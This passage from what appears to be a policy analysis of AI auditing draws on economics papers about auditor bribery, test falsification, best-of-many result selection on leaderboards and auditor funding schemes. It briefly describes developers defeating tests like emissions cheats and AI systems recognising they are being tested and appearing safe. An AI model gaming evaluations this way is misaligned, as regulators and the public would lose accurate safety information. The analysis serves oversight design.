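*Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarrée, 2006) studies a principal that cannot commit to an audit plan. Henke lists it among the models in which allowing some corruption is optimal. Because the result depends on the principal's inability to commit, a law that required a fixed share of re-audits, chosen by lottery and paid for in advance, would weaken the case for tolerating corruption. But in another of Henke's models, a principal that receives a strong private signal before auditing may do better if it has not committed to a plan. For example, an AI regulator that got a credible tip from a company's employee would want to re-audit that company even if the lottery had not picked it.

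### Keeping the auditor's incentives secret

A developer that knows exactly what an auditor stands to lose by cheating can offer a slightly larger bribe. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies what happens if the principal varies the monitor's (auditor's) wage at random and the agent (developer) doesn't know the wage. If the principal catches a false report with probability q and the monitor then loses the wage w, the monitor accepts any bribe above qw.

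Suppose a developer could save $20 million by skipping safety work, and a flag would cost it $50 million. If all auditors earn the same known wage, the regulator has to make the bribe cost at least $20 million. The smallest bribe an auditor will accept is 15% of the wage, so the wage must be 20/0.15 ≈ $133 million. If the regulator instead pays this wage to 40% of auditors and nothing to the rest, and the developer can't tell which are which, the average wage falls to $53 million. A developer that offers a tiny bribe then has a 40% chance of meeting an auditor who refuses, for an expected loss of $20 million, which cancels the saving. A bribe large enough for every auditor would also cost $20 million. Ortner and Chassang's best distribution, which spreads wages over the whole range, lowers the average wage to about $31 million.

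These wages are far higher than ordinary audit fees because detection is so unlikely, though the future business an auditor would lose if caught could make up part of them. Ortner and Chassang compare the high-wage group to undercover police in New York who posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. The contractors couldn't tell which inspectors were safe to approach.

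Random wages can backfire if auditors already differ in ways the developer can't see. Ortner and Chassang add a private reluctance to lie, which could come from guilt or professional pride. Random wages then reduce crime more than a fixed wage with the same budget if weak reluctance is more common than strong reluctance over the relevant range, but a fixed wage works better if strong reluctance is more common. A regulator probably wouldn't know which case it was in.

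A regulator whose auditors already earn different wages could use their reports to judge whether changing those wages would reduce violations. Ortner and Chassang show that if the auditors with high and low wages together report more flags than those in the middle, after weighting to keep the average wage the same, a small move towards the extremes will reduce violations. The regulator should compare auditors at one point in time, because a rise in total flags after a change in pay could mean either more unsafe systems or fewer bribes. The method also requires the regulator to match auditors with developers independently of the auditors' wages, and to have many audits to compare. Frontier AI has few developers, so there would be little data.

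The scheme also works only if the regulator can commit to the random wages and auditors can't prove their wages to the developer. The second condition conflicts with the disclosure that AI auditors use to show their independence. An auditor that publishes its funders, contracts and conflicts of interest also gives the developer a good estimate of the bribe it would accept.

### The budget needed to deter a briber

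When the auditor reports a probability instead of flagging or clearing the system, the developer may want to buy only a small change in it. In the earlier scoring-rule example, where the developer paid for each point of distortion, no finite payment made the auditor fully honest. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, find that a finite budget can be enough if the briber is rational and instead promises each expert a share of the final decision, such as an amount for every dollar a city spends on flood barriers. The briber then pays bribes even on spending that would have happened anyway.

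To see why this matters, suppose a regulator lets a developer sell to a share 1 − r of customers, where r is the risk that the auditor reports. Access to all customers is worth $50 million. The regulator scores the auditor with K[1 − (r − x)²], as before, and the developer promises it C multiplied by the share of customers. An auditor whose true estimate is m then reports m − C/(2K), and the developer's profit in millions is

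(50 − C)(1 − m + C/(2K)).

At C = 0, a small increase in C raises this profit only if 50/(2K) is greater than 1 − m. If m is 12%, no bribe is worth paying once K reaches about $28 million. The developer would have to pay the auditor for the 88% of customers it could have reached without a bribe, and the few extra customers it gained wouldn't cover the cost.

A developer that knew the auditor's true estimate could get around this by paying only for the difference between m and r. Some bribe would then be profitable whatever the value of K. Developers often know their systems better than their auditors do, so this is a serious weakness when the argument is applied to AI. The scheme also works only if the regulator can later observe whether the system was unsafe.

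Wüthrich and colleagues show that if the decision is a linear function of the average of n experts' reports, the necessary budget is proportional to the briber's potential gain and to the square of the function's slope, and inversely proportional to n. A yes-or-no approval at 9% is a very steep rule, because a tiny change in the report can reverse the decision. A regulator could make bribery less attractive by releasing systems in stages, with wider access as the estimated risk falls. It could also average several auditors' estimates, but dividing a fixed budget among them would give each less reason to investigate carefully.

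### When nobody offers a bribe

Few ties between AI developers and their auditors resemble a bribe for a false report, so one could object that collusion-proof contracts solve a problem AI auditing doesn't have.

Tirole anticipated part of this objection. He modelled hidden transfers as money only for convenience, and expected most of them to take other forms because cash is easier to prove. For example, defence contractors gave jobs to civil servants they had dealt with, and could always say they were hiring talented people. Repeated dealings, social custom and a sense of honour can enforce an unspoken understanding.

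Much of the analysis still applies if the regulator can estimate what the relationship is worth to the auditor. Suppose an auditor believes a flag will end its access. Without a reward, A will report the flag only if that access is worth less than its expected penalty of $3 million, while B will report it if the access is worth less than $60 million. Unlike a ban on bribes, this penalty doesn't require the regulator to prove a side deal, because it depends only on the false report.

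A developer has to give up money to pay a bribe, so it stops when the bribe costs more than the approval is worth. But continued access may cost the developer almost nothing and still be worth millions to the auditor, so the developer's costs no longer limit its influence. If the auditor simply wants the developer to succeed, no bribe is needed. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision when experts have such interests of their own. A larger budget can only reduce the distortion.

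The contracts work even less well against the mild influence that there is evidence of in AI. When METR left out some unflattering claims, for example, a back-check would have found no false report to penalise. A regulator could leave the auditor less to decide by specifying more of what a report must include. Tirole predicts that organisations worried about collusion will rely on impersonal rules for the same reason, even though rules leave some of the supervisor's knowledge unused.

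Tirole's other remedy is to keep relationships between supervisors and agents short, so that the two sides have less time to build up favours. Outside consultants have short relationships of this kind, but Tirole notes that they are expensive and often get limited access to information. An embedded auditor that spends months inside a company can find faults that a visitor would miss, but it also has more to lose if the company doesn't invite it back.

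## Designing tests that withstand manipulation

Even if a contract keeps the auditor honest, the developer can still alter the system before the audit. Some car makers installed software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer could falsify a test in the same way.

A regulator can design the test to account for falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, derive the best test in a model where the regulator first announces the test and the developer then secretly decides whether to falsify. The test produces a signal, and the regulator approves or rejects the system. The burden of falsifying is greater the further the system is from the one it imitates, and can include technical work, expected fines and damage to the developer's reputation.

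### Why a more accurate test can do worse

In the worked example, 20% of systems are unsafe and approval is worth $50 million to the developer. Suppose it costs $40 million to make an unsafe system look exactly like a safe one. An honest A clears 95% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones, so falsifying raises an unsafe system's chance of approval by 90 percentage points. That increase is worth $45 million, which is $5 million more than the falsification costs. If the regulator trusts A, the developer therefore disguises every unsafe system, A clears 95% of all systems, and the value per system is 0.95 × (−1.2) = −1.14.

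With auditor B, falsifying raises the chance from 20% to 90%, which is worth only $35 million, so developers don't tamper with their systems and B keeps its usual value of 0.32. A still ranks above B in the Blackwell order, but that order assumes the inputs are fixed, and here they change with the choice of auditor.

The regulator can do better than B by making A less accurate. If A randomly changes one in nine of its clears to flags, falsifying adds 80 points, worth exactly $40 million. Assuming developers don't falsify when they gain nothing by it, the value is 8/9 × 0.66 ≈ 0.59.

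Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021), in an earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification*, solve the case with two states in general. Nobody falsifies as long as the gap between a safe system's chance of approval and an unsafe one's is no larger than the cost of falsifying, measured as a share of what approval is worth. The share here is 0.8. With a perfectly accurate test to start from, the regulator can keep the gap at 0.8 by rejecting some safe systems or by approving some unsafe ones:

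| Rule | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Value if 20% are unsafe | Value if 5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | −1.20 | 0.45 |
| Reject some safe systems | 80% | 0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Approve some unsafe systems | 100% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Perfect test, if nobody could falsify | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The better choice depends on what the regulator would do without a test. If it would reject every system, it should use a test that rejects some safe ones. If it would approve every system, as it would when only 5% are unsafe, it should use a test that approves some unsafe ones. Adding $10 million to the expected fine for falsifying would make the perfect test usable in both cases.

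The test itself has to do the random flagging, so that the regulator can't tell which flagged systems are safe. Otherwise the regulator would want to approve those systems, and the developer would again gain from falsifying results. If the test flags every unsafe system and a random fifth of safe ones, 56% of flagged systems are unsafe, so the regulator is willing to reject them all.

### A stricter standard, with some approvals below it

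When systems have more than two levels of safety, the regulator can also raise the standard. In an example from Perez-Richet and Skreta, a system is worth −3, 1 or 3 to the regulator if approved, and imitating a better system costs the developer a fifth of the value of approval per point. If the test passes both 1 and 3, the developer of a −3 system will imitate a 1, because doing so costs only 80% of what approval is worth. If the test passes only 3, imitation would cost that developer 120%, so it doesn't try. The developer of a system worth 1 still spends 40% to make it look like a 3, and gets approval. The regulator ends up with exactly the approvals it wants because the developer of an acceptable system games the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best test generally needs it.

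They call the level a system must appear to reach the operational standard, as opposed to the baseline standard of 0 that the regulator really cares about. In one of their illustrations, a system's value to the regulator is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 2, and imitating a system d points better costs γd/(1 + d) of the value of approval. Their formulas give these results:

| γ | Operational standard | Approval at or above 0 | Approval just below 0 | Approval reaches zero at |
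|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | −1.33 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 80% | 13% | −2 |

When falsifying is expensive (γ = 2), a stricter standard is enough. At γ = 1.3, even with the standard as high as it can go, the developer of a system just below 0 can meet it by falsifying, at a cost of 87% of what approval is worth. The developer would do so if honesty meant certain rejection. A 13% chance of approval makes honesty equally attractive, so the regulator approves 13% of such systems instead of all of them. At γ = 1, guaranteeing approval to every system that meets the standard would make falsifying worthwhile even for very bad systems, so the regulator also has to reject a fifth of the good ones.

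Developers of borderline safe systems pay for this. At γ = 1.3, the developer of a system just above 0 would spend about $43 million to win an approval worth $50 million.

The design also depends on worse systems being more expensive to disguise. That is plausible for cars, because a dirtier car needs a bigger cut in its measured emissions to pass. But if an AI system can tell that it is being tested, making it look perfectly safe may cost little more than making it look barely safe, and a stricter standard would then exclude few unsafe systems. If falsifying is free and the regulator can't detect it, no test in the model is useful.

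### Detecting falsification

This last result changes if the regulator can see how often a developer falsifies, though not which systems are affected. Falsification then makes the developer's good grades less convincing, an effect Perez-Richet and Skreta call devaluation. The test needs more than two grades to exploit this effect.

In the worked example, suppose the developer can falsify at no cost and the test gives three grades. Safe systems get the middle grade 1 time in 12 and otherwise the high one. Unsafe systems get the middle grade 1 time in 30 and otherwise the low one. The regulator approves systems with a high or middle grade, though a middle grade only just justifies approval. If the developer disguises even a few unsafe systems, the regulator starts to reject middle grades. If it disguises more than 40% of them, the regulator rejects high grades too. At 40%, the developer's gain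 from extra high grades exactly equals its loss from rejected middle grades, so it has no reason to disguise any. The regulator gets 0.73 per system out of a possible 0.80. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that, with two states and finer grades, the regulator can always get at least half the value of full information.

These results assume that detection is perfect and that the developer can't make a safe system look unsafe. They also assume that the developer sets its falsification policy before it knows which systems are safe, whereas a real developer might falsify only once a system seemed likely to fail. A regulator that could commit to rejecting any developer it caught falsifying would get the full 0.80 without special grades. The three-grade test is therefore most useful to a regulator that can detect falsification but can't credibly threaten to punish it.

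### Rules that make falsifying pointless

It would be odd for a safety regulator to encourage productive falsification. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) studies rules that give nobody a reason to falsify. Under these rules, the difference in the chance of approval between any two scores can't exceed the cost of falsifying the lower score to reach the higher one.

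The best falsification-proof rule depends on how the cost of faking a score grows with the distance between the true score and the faked one. If each additional point costs less to fake than the last, the chance of approval follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable systems. If the cost is the square of the distance, very small falsifications cost almost nothing, so the only falsification-proof rule gives every score the same chance of approval.

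A falsification-proof rule can leave the regulator only slightly worse off. In one numerical example, it reduces the regulator's surplus by 6.25% and raises applicants' total payoff by 144%, because they no longer spend money on falsifying. An AI regulator might not care much about saving developers money. But Perez-Richet and Skreta also prove that, when falsifying has economies of scale, a falsification-proof rule is the best possible rule if falsification harms outsiders enough. Their example of such harm comes from Germany, where organ donations fell by 20% to 40% after a scandal over transplant providers manipulating the liver allocation system.

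The rule has a drawback that would matter more in AI. Every failing system is at least as likely to be approved as under the rule that relies on productive falsification, and some are more likely to be.

### Reporting the best of many results

A developer that can test many times and publish only the best result may not need to falsify anything. Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena had an undisclosed policy of letting a few companies test many models privately and withhold scores they didn't like. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and showed that choosing the best score biases the ranking upwards. Many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the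 team also confirmed the effect by submitting private variants of its own.

Selection of this kind can help the person reading the results. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare one random result with the best of k results. Suppose a good model scores one point higher than a bad one on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and an evaluator is willing to accept 5% of bad models:

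| What the evaluator sees | Score required | Bad models accepted | Good models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random result | 1.64 | 5% | 26% |
| Best of 27, and it knows this | 2.89 | 5% | 55% |
| Best of 27, but it thinks the result is random | 1.64 | 75% | 98% or more |

Very high scores are rare under normally distributed noise, so the best of 27 results varies only about half as much as a single result. An evaluator who knows about the selection can raise the required score and judge more accurately than from a single unselected result. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead, selection doesn't change this evaluator's accuracy.

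Reporting only the best result is harmful when the noise is exponential. Suppose noise can only add to a model's score, so that any score below 1 proves the model is bad. A bad model scores below 1 in 63% of single results, but the best of 27 results is below 1 only about four times in a million. Safety tests may often resemble this case more than the case with normally distributed noise. One run in which a model helps with an attack can prove more than 26 runs in which it refuses, and a developer that reports only its best run leaves that one out.

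The gain under normal noise also requires the evaluator to know about the selection. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in another version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, state the result for anticipated selection and treat unanticipated selection separately. The public didn't know about Chatbot Arena's policy, so the leaderboard's readers were closer to the last row of the table. The comparison isn't exact, because Meta's variants were different models, so the best score may partly have reflected a better model. But the version on the leaderboard didn't have to match the one the public could use.

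Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time. Publishing every score is safer than disclosing only the number of tests, since a reader with all the scores can always pick out the best one. It might also help developers. In an earlier draft of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) find that selection hurts both the researcher and the evaluator when extreme results are fairly common, selection is mild, and the evaluator is inclined to reject. A researcher in that position would gain from a binding promise not to select.

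Private tests also gave companies data to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. One remedy is to keep test questions secret, though this may not always work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI developers and customers and found that secret tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few.

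### Entry fees that keep unsafe developers away

The regulator could also try to stop unsafe systems from reaching the test. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose that developers pay a fee to enter the market and choose a licence whose value depends on later evidence about their system. The rules work if non-compliant developers cannot expect to earn back the fee from any licence, while every compliant developer can profit from at least one.

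With auditor A, an unsafe system has a 5% chance of winning an approval worth $50 million, so its developer expects $2.5 million. A $3 million fee would deter that developer from applying. The developer of a safe system expects $47.5 million and would still apply. If unsafe developers can falsify for $40 million, they expect to make 47.5 − 40 = $7.5 million, so the fee has to exceed that, say $8 million. Only safe systems then apply, A clears 95% of them, and the value per system is 0.76. That is better than the 0.59 from adding random flags, because safe developers pay a fee instead of losing approvals.

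The developer must know whether its system is safe, and the regulator must know roughly what approval is worth. If approval were worth $500 million, the fee would have to be between $435 million and $475 million, which few developers could pay in advance. The regulator must also keep acting on flags even though, once the fee works, every flag is a false alarm.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proves that such rules can perfectly separate compliant from non-compliant developers only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. (The full condition is that the set of non-compliant distributions of evidence is closed and convex.) Checklists often don't meet this condition. Suppose a system must score at least 70 on each of two safety tests. One model scores 100 and 50, and another scores 50 and 100, so both fail. A developer that sends each query to either model with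 equal probability averages 75 on both tests and passes.

The regulator can reject any result that such a mixture could imitate, but it will then turn away some compliant developers. It can instead set a standard for a weighted average of the two scores, which avoids the problem. But for AI safety, an average could be worse than the loophole, because a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks doesn't make up for its willingness to help with biological weapons.

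### When the auditor alters the report

Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that the developer alters the test's inputs and that nobody alters its results, so their remedies are poorly suited to an auditor that suppresses flags.

Random rejections make falsifying less attractive because the developer has to pay for it before knowing how the test will turn out. They don't discourage bribery in the same way, because the developer can wait for the auditor's finding and pay only if it is a flag. It can therefore offer a bribe of up to the full $50 million, whatever the odds built into the test. Random flags also let the auditor do favours in a new way. If A is supposed to flag one in nine of the systems it finds safe, it could spare a particular client, and a back-check would find nothing wrong because the system is safe. The regulator should therefore make the random selection itself, after the auditor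 has reported.

A stricter standard discourages falsification when worse systems are more expensive to disguise, but an auditor may charge the same to hide a serious fault as a minor one. The auditor would charge more to hide serious faults if back-checks caught them more often than minor ones.

The findings on selection carry over better because they depend on the number of test results, not on who chose among them. If the auditor reports the best of five runs for each of five variants, and the developer then picks the best variant, the regulator sees the best of 25 results. If the regulator knows about only one of these choices, it will set its standard too low.

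A developer that can either falsify a test or pay the auditor to suppress a flag will choose whichever costs less. Without a reward for flags, auditor A would suppress one for little more than $3 million, so a test that makes falsification unprofitable at $40 million would not stop the developer from cheating. Auditor B would want at least $60 million, so with B falsification is the main danger.

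The two methods can also make each other cheaper. If partial falsification fooled two thirds of the back-checks that would otherwise expose suppression, the chance of exposure would fall from 15% to 5%, and B's price would fall from $60 million to $20 million. The developer could then afford both methods if the falsification cost less than $30 million. Devaluation could also fail, because it depends on somebody reporting the falsification, and that may be the auditor's job.

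### Approving systems that fail

When 5% of systems are unsafe, the rule that approves some unsafe systems is worth 0.85 and the rule that approves none is worth 0.76. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 of them unsafe, the first rule approves 190 more safe systems than the second, along with 10 unsafe ones. Every realistic test lets some unsafe systems through, and auditor A would miss two or three of the 50 by mistake. But if one of the 10 caused an accident, the regulator would have to explain that it had known the system might be unsafe and let a lottery decide.

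The regulator could get the same result by testing a random 80% of systems and approving the rest untested. All safe systems would still get approval, along with 20% of unsafe ones, but the regulator would never knowingly approve a system that had failed. Tax authorities work similarly when they examine only some returns. The developer would have to decide whether to falsify before learning whether its system would be tested.

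For the most dangerous AI systems, the case for approving systems that fail is weak even apart from the politics. In the 5% example, the case disappears once approving an unsafe system does more than 19 times as much harm as approving a safe one does good, and the harm from a catastrophe could easily be greater than that. The regulator should then reject some safe systems. Developers would dislike this and might sue, but it would be easier to defend after an accident.

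## Who should select and pay the auditor

The contracts and tests described so far are for cases where a regulator hires the auditor and sets the terms, but in AI auditing today the developer usually does both. Many people now want outsiders to check AI systems, but they disagree about who should choose the auditors and who should fund them. These choices could determine whether audits are worth having. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

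| Proposal | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Main check on a lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private auditors | Developer | Developer | Government can revoke the licence |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of the developer's premium | The insurer loses money on claims |
| Clearinghouse or common fund | Regulator or clearinghouse | Fees from all developers | The auditor can lose its accreditation |
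| Public auditor | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Legislators and courts |

### Licensed auditors that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, is the main proponent of what she calls regulatory markets. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments know little about the most advanced models beyond what companies choose to disclose, because companies build them in secret and outside researchers can't reproduce them. Hadfield wants to draw private investment and innovation into regulation, so that somebody other than the developers has a reason to work out how to oversee these models.

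In a regulatory market, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to secure them. Every developer has to hire one of these regulators. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) add in *Both Eyes Open* that the regulators might be able to fine developers and demand audits. If a private regulator's clients miss the government's targets, the government may not renew the regulator's licence.

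Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a voluntary arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). A developer could opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. The body would oversee the whole company, because models change almost weekly and a rule about one model soon goes out of date. The government could authorise any number of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball takes no position on which approach would work best.

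American bills usually call such bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs), and Connecticut has enacted a pilot. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the case for IVOs before arguing against it. Supporters say that legislators and agencies understand frontier systems less well than the companies that build them, and that rules written in advance can't keep up with the technology. They argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition gives these verifiers a reason to improve and update their standards.

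Licensing adds to the incentives described earlier, since an auditor with a valuable licence has more to lose from a false report. Hadfield's version also stops developers from avoiding audits altogether, but Ball's lets them opt out, which limits how strict a certifier can be. If protection from lawsuits is worth $5 million a year to a developer, a certifier that demands $6 million of safety work a year will lose the client. Neither plan does much about the developer's other ways to influence the auditor. The developer still picks the auditor, pays the fee, decides whether to rehire it, and can offer its staff jobs.

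### The race to leniency

AI Frontiers objects that a verifier whose clients choose and pay it has a financial reason not to hold them to high standards. The worked example shows how strong this incentive could be even without a bribe. Auditor A clears 77% of systems when it is honest. A lenient rival that cleared everything would raise a developer's chance of an approval worth $50 million by 23 percentage points, so a developer that didn't know whether its system was safe would pay up to $11.5 million more for the rival. One that knew its system was unsafe would pay up to $47.5 million more, and even one that knew its system was safe would pay up to $2.5 million more to avoid a false alarm.

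Developers, by contrast, would pay little extra for accuracy. Auditor B clears 76% of systems, nearly the same share as A, so the developer that is unsure about its system would pay only $500,000 more for A than for B, even though A's reports are worth twice as much to the regulator. Competition for developers' business would reward auditors for being cheap and lenient, and would reward skill mainly where it made the audit cheaper.

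The threat of losing its licence discourages an auditor from being lenient. Suppose the government finds out about 15% of the unsafe systems that an auditor clears, and revokes the licence each time. A lenient auditor would then have a 3% chance of losing its licence with each audit, compared with 0.15% for an honest auditor. If developers paid the lenient auditor the full $11.5 million extra per audit, leniency would be profitable unless the licence was worth more than about $400 million.

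Few licences would be worth that much in a competitive market, because competition keeps auditors' profits low. The government could make each licence more valuable by issuing only a few, but that would reduce the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The government could also try to catch more false reports. Hadfield separately proposes a national register of frontier models, in which developers would tell the government in confidence about each model's size, training data, safety tests and known risks. Officials would then have some information that didn't come through the private regulators, although it would still come from the developers.

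Defenders of private auditing have other replies. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among the private bodies and the companies they oversee. Bova and colleagues suggest that developers might pay more for a prestigious auditor, since customers may not trust a company whose rival has passed a more relevant and reliable test. This is plausible when the customer is a bank buying an AI system, but less so when the risks fall on people who aren't customers.

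### Paying auditors who find nothing

A government that paid the auditors would still have to decide what to pay them for. Bova and colleagues compare two schemes in a model of a regulatory market. One pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. The other, which they call "vigilant", pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that turn out to have missed an unsafe company. The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), calls the bounties "adversarial incentives".

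The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one never does. Being thorough costs an auditor 1 unit more than it can earn back in fees. The government can't tell in advance which auditors are thorough, but the companies can, and they know how good their auditor is before they decide whether to develop their system safely.

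In a model by Bova and colleagues, companies race in pairs to reach a valuable market first. In the main example, skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. With the 1.5-times speed advantage, the companies as a group are better off being safe when the risk of disaster is above about 33%, but without auditing they learn to be unsafe until the risk reaches about 78%. Auditing can help most between these two levels, a range the paper calls the dilemma zone.

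With a payment of 1.2 units, an auditor's average income, after the extra cost of thoroughness, is:

| How companies behave | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, careless auditing pays better than thorough auditing in every row. A larger bounty would make thorough auditing profitable if companies were always unsafe, but companies would respond by behaving safely around thorough auditors, leaving those auditors with nobody to catch. In the model, auditors and companies copy their more successful peers. In the long run, no auditor invests in thorough methods, and companies behave as if there were no audits.

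The vigilant scheme pays auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. When companies are safe only around thorough auditors, a thorough auditor keeps its payment and a careless one loses it. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough. If careless auditors also caught some unsafe companies, the payment would have to be larger, because those auditors would sometimes keep it. The scheme makes thorough auditing common in the dilemma zone, though not universal. If companies become safe whatever the auditor does, careless auditors earn more, so thorough auditors become less careful and some companies return to unsafe behaviour.

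This result is compatible with the earlier one, that auditor A needs a reward of $47 million per flag to stay honest, because the two address different problems. The reward keeps an auditor from selling a fault it has already found, and the earlier result assumes that a fifth of systems are unsafe whatever the auditor does. Bova and colleagues ask how an auditor can afford to look for faults once good auditing has made them rare. A regulator facing both problems might want to combine a regular payment with a reward for flags, but in the model's tests this works only if the reward is small. Moving 10% of the budget into such rewards weakened the vigilant scheme slightly, and moving 20% destabilised it completely.

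The model underestimates the cost of the vigilant scheme because it assumes the government finds every unsafe company that an auditor misses. Suppose the government finds only 15%, as in the worked example. A careless auditor then keeps its payment 85% of the time, so the payment has to be about 6.7 times the extra cost of thoroughness, instead of just above that cost. To stop bribery as well, the payment would have to be about $333 million per audit, the same amount A would need to have at stake to stay honest without a reward.

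Bova acknowledges that the model leaves out capture and that a developer's rewards might outweigh the government's. The paper argues that a developer would struggle to collude with most auditors in a large and varied market. That would be reassuring if the regulator assigned auditors, but a developer that chooses its own needs only one that will cooperate. Frontier AI also has few developers, which matters because cutting the number of AI companies in the model from 50 to 10 made the vigilant scheme less effective. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 had no effect.

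### A simulation of an evaluator that lives on fees

A developer's money can also distort results even when the evaluator never changes a score. Dave and colleagues tested this in a simulated AI market with six developers, one evaluator that runs public benchmarks, a regulator, several kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 simulated months. They compared runs in which the evaluator was independent with runs in which it was a company that earned money from the developers it scored.

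Switching to the company version changed four things at once. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model each month and have only the best score count. Those that paid also got early access to new benchmarks, which corrected 70% of the error in their beliefs about how the evaluator would weight different abilities. Some developers received an allowance from a parent company or investors to spend on submissions. The evaluator collected the fees and could raise money from investors.

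One might expect the richest developers to buy the most attempts and pull further ahead. In 30 runs where the developers followed fixed rules, market concentration did rise, by 0.041 on an index that runs from near 0 to 1 for a monopoly. But when language models made the developers' decisions, in two pairs of runs, it fell:

| Change when the evaluator depends on fees | First pair | Second pair |
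|---|---|---|
| Concentration index | −0.019 | −0.039 |
| Market share of the leader | −3.2 points | −4.1 points |
| Average share of budget spent on safety | −0.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Gap between scores and customer satisfaction | +0.011 | +0.008 |

A developer called Apex won in both pairs. It gained about 8 points of market share on average while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by about 2 points. Its allowance was less than a sixth of the two largest. Dave and colleagues think it gained because it was well placed to use the extra submissions, not because it was safer.

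Two pairs of runs are far too few to establish any of this, and the rise in concentration under fixed rules could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.20). The simulation also has only two settings, so it can't show whether slight dependence causes slight harm. The last row of the table is probably the most useful result for an AI regulator. In both pairs, scores became a slightly worse guide to what customers got, even though the evaluator correctly reported every result it counted. A penalty for false reports would not address this problem, but ending payment per attempt or publishing every attempt would.

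### Insurers as auditors

AI Frontiers proposes replacing certification with mandatory liability insurance. The developer would have to buy cover for the harm its systems might cause, and the insurer would assess the risk. An auditor working for the insurer would have no reason to please the developer, and the insurer would lose money if the auditor missed a fault.

Suppose an unsafe system causes $1 billion of insured harm. If auditor A clears a system, there is still a 1.3% chance that it is unsafe, so the insurer would charge about $13 million plus its costs. If A flags the system, the expected claim is about $826 million, and no developer would pay a premium that high for an approval worth $50 million. The premium would block the release even if no regulator read A's report.

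LawAI, a research institute, makes a further argument by analogy with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses next to it, but the owner has little reason to consider that benefit. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood does consider it, so it may push for precautions that no single owner would pay for. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for research into faults their systems share.

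The mechanism works only if the policy is large enough. If the insurer's liability were capped at $50 million, its expected loss on a flagged system would be about $41 million, and a developer might pay the premium and release the system anyway. In this example, the cap has to be above about $60 million for a flag to stop the release. No private insurer could cover the full harm from a catastrophe, so insurers would ignore any losses beyond their policy limits or their own assets.

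Insurers have a conflict of interest too, because they earn money by selling policies and a large developer is a valuable customer. An insurer that chose a strict auditor might lose the developer's business to one that didn't. The more lenient insurer eventually pays more in claims, but an underwriter whose bonus depends on this year's sales may have left by then. Insurance therefore replaces the developer's direct control over the auditor's fee with a weaker influence over the insurer. It doesn't stop the developer from offering auditors jobs, and the developer still controls their access, although an insurer can refuse to cover what it can't inspect.

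Insurers would also have trouble pricing the risk. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether their claimed safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and it never developed the checks that would have let insurers reduce risk instead of just charging for it. CSIS is mainly concerned with businesses that use AI. An insurer of frontier developers would know which models it was covering, but it would have almost no past catastrophes to use in estimating losses.

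Trout (2024) proposes that the government, rather than private insurers, promise to cover AI disasters and charge developers a mandatory fee for each training run above a certain size. The recommended fee would depend on the effective computing power used, as a proxy for risk. Auditors' reports would not affect the fee, so developers could not lower it by influencing an auditor. But two developers using the same computing power would pay the same fee, even if one was much more careful. If the government gave careful developers a discount, it would need auditors to identify them, and developers would again have a reason to influence the auditors.

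### Assigned auditors and common funds

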